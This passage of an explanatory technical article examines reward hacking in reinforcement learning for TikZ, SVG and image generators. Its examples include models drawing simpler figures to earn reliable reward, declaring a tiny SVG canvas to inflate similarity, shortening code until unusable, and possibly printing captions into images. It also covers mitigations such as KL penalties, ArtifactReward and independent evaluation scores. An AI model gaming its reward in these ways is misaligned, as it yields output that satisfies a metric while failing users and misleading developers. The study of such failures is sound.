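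Reinforcement learning raised the average human rating of the two TikZilla models by 0.75 and 0.67 points on the five-point scale. Part of this improvement came from more reliable code, since programs that failed to compile were automatically given a 1. For the smaller model, the share of programs that compiled rose from 89% to 98%.

A higher compile rate can raise the average score even when the finished figures score lower. Greisinger and Eger also applied reinforcement learning to the original Qwen2.5-3B, without first training it on human-written TikZ. Its DreamSim score rose from 0.315 to 0.505, and the share of programs that compiled rose from 52% to 98%. If programs that failed to compile were scored as zero, the average for finished figures fell from about 0.61 to 0.52. Before training, the easier figures were probably more likely to compile, which may explain some of the fall. But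 the programs also became 40% shorter, so the model may have learned to draw simple figures that reliably get a modest reward.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\text{objective} = \text{average reward} - \beta \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If one output earns Δ more reward than another, the best solution to this trade-off multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by *e*^(Δ/β).

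Suppose the starting model copies in 1% of its outputs, and a copy earns 0.12 more than a drawing. If all the drawings earn the same, the penalty has these effects:

| Strength of penalty (β) | Share of copies after full training |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3% |
| 0.04 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% |

A strong penalty limits both copying and useful learning, because it depends on how far the probabilities move, whether or not the change is an improvement. With β at 0.10, if a correct drawing's reward is 0.02 higher than a flawed one's, training raises its probability relative to the flawed one by only 22%. The penalty also helps less with a model that already copies often, because it preserves that behaviour.

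All three studies of graphics code trained without this penalty. Rodriguez and colleagues had tested the penalty for 150 steps and found that the reward rose further without it. They suggested that SVG's strict syntax and the reward already kept the model's outputs within a narrow range. But they ran this test on redrawing images, where the model receives no caption to copy. A higher reward is also weak evidence for removing a safeguard against reward hacking. It remains untested whether the penalty would have prevented copying in their text-to-SVG training.

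### Other ways to exploit an image reward

A model can exploit even a similarity score that compares its images with references. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to redraw images as SVG files, they originally compared each redrawn image with its reference at the size set by the SVG file. The model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit, which shrank both images until most of their detail disappeared and made the score artificially high. Fixing the size to that of the reference image solved the problem.

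The model also exploited a reward for short code. A program half as long as the human-made one received the full reward, and shortening it further did not lower the reward. In some runs, the programs kept getting shorter until the output was unusable. The team got more stable results by giving this reward a weight of 0.1 at first and increasing it later.

For models that generate pixels, the most detailed analysis is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026). They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used three rewards separately and then combined the first two:

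- **HPS** is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which images people will prefer.
- **Grounding DINO** is an object detector that checks for the objects in the prompt.
- **ORM** is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

The team tracked eight scores over runs of about 3,000 steps each. Training with the object detector or ORM raised the reward but lowered scores for aesthetics and human preference. Training with HPS improved aesthetic scores but made the requested objects less accurate, and the HPS run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier results but didn't solve the problem.

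The models trained with HPS produced oversaturated colours, and the other two rewards led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. All the rewards led to distorted or duplicated objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues do not include copied text among the problems they describe.

This doesn't show that image generators are safe from caption copying. None of the rewards was a plain CLIPScore, and an object detector is unlikely to score an image higher for containing a sentence. Janus-Pro may also have written legible captions too rarely for training to reinforce them.

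### A reward for images without artefacts

Hong and colleagues tested whether existing rewards penalised these defects, using 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing. The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs.

The team's remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a yes-or-no question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The team improved the question rather than retraining the model. An automatic procedure started with a simple version, repeatedly examined the model's mistakes on labelled images, rewrote the question and kept the versions that worked best. This needed only about 200 images. ArtifactReward was 80% accurate on the pairs.

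They then added it to each training setup and had GPT-4o grade the results on WISE, a benchmark that tests whether images reflect knowledge about the world. These are the results for the larger Janus-Pro:

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
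| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS alone improved aesthetics but made the images less realistic and less consistent with their prompts. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above its original level but lowered aesthetics somewhat. With the smaller model, though, HPS alone improved all three grades. Realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452 with HPS alone, and to 0.576 with ArtifactReward added. A model can therefore exploit its reward in some ways and still improve overall.

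In its current form, ArtifactReward probably wouldn't stop caption copying. Its final question is mainly about faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, which a neatly printed sentence doesn't have. The method could be adapted by labelling images for unrequested text, as long as the judge also received the prompt and examples where the text belonged.

### Why improvement needs a separate score

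A rise in the training score can come from better drawings, from exploiting weaknesses in the score, or from both. The score can't distinguish these causes, because training rewards any change that raises it. Testing on new captions can reveal memorisation, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a model that has learned to print its prompt can do so with any caption.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on SigLIP similarity and reported other scores. The table shows results for the model before and after training, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, one of the strongest models they tested. The last row is a separate test of attributes, positions and counting, which Gemini 2.5 Flash graded out of 100.

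| Score | Before training | After training | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.184 | 0.272 | 0.284 |
| DINO similarity to reference | 0.204 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Questions answered correctly from the image | 0.325 | 0.596 | 0.584 |
| Predicted human preference | 0.125 | 0.164 | 0.181 |
| Attributes, positions and counting | 8.8 | 60.8 | 84.8 |

CLIPScore and the preference score, which is based on CLIP, add little independent evidence, because CLIP and SigLIP were trained on the same task and both respond to written words. DINO similarity and the graded test are more informative, and both rose substantially, so the model's drawing had clearly improved. Ordinary text elements can't explain these gains, because the ban on text tags also applied in evaluation.

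Scored separately, the trained model slightly beat Claude on questions about the image but trailed it by 24 points on the graded test. Some comparisons may also make the trained model look better than it is. The standard prompt for the graded test didn't mention the ban, so a competing model could have lost all credit for adding a harmless label.

Checks during training can reveal losses that don't show in an average. Between steps 360 and 900, the model's grade for matching colours to objects rose from 81.0 to 86.3, but its grade for counting fell from 60.0 to 53.8. A developer who watched only the SigLIP reward would have missed the drop in counting.

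One of the study's strongest claims relies on the training score. Chen and colleagues estimated that the early model would need between a million and 100 million attempts per prompt for its best drawing to match those of the later models. They extrapolated this from fewer attempts and measured quality with the same SigLIP model that supplied the reward. The estimate shows how effectively training raised the SigLIP score, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the drawings improved.

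The encoder used for the reward can also affect style. Models trained with a CLIP reward tended to use plain red and blue, while those trained with SigLIP tended to use muted shades. Judging the results with the same encoder would reward the style that training with it had produced.

An evaluation judge that differs from the one used in training is not always independent of it. Rodriguez and colleagues trained with one version of Qwen2.5-VL and evaluated with a larger version, which may share some of its weaknesses. Their accuracy grade on photograph captions rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5, a much clearer gain than the one in CLIPScore. They argued that CLIP is poorly suited to SVG drawings, which is plausible, but human ratings would have been a better test.

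To check for caption copying, a developer can run the redaction test on the model before and after training, using the same captions. If the original score rises by six points and the redacted score by five, most of the gain comes from the drawings. If only the original score rises, the gain depends on text in the images. The developer can then count long runs of words copied from the captions to see whether the model has learned to label its figures or to print its prompts in them.
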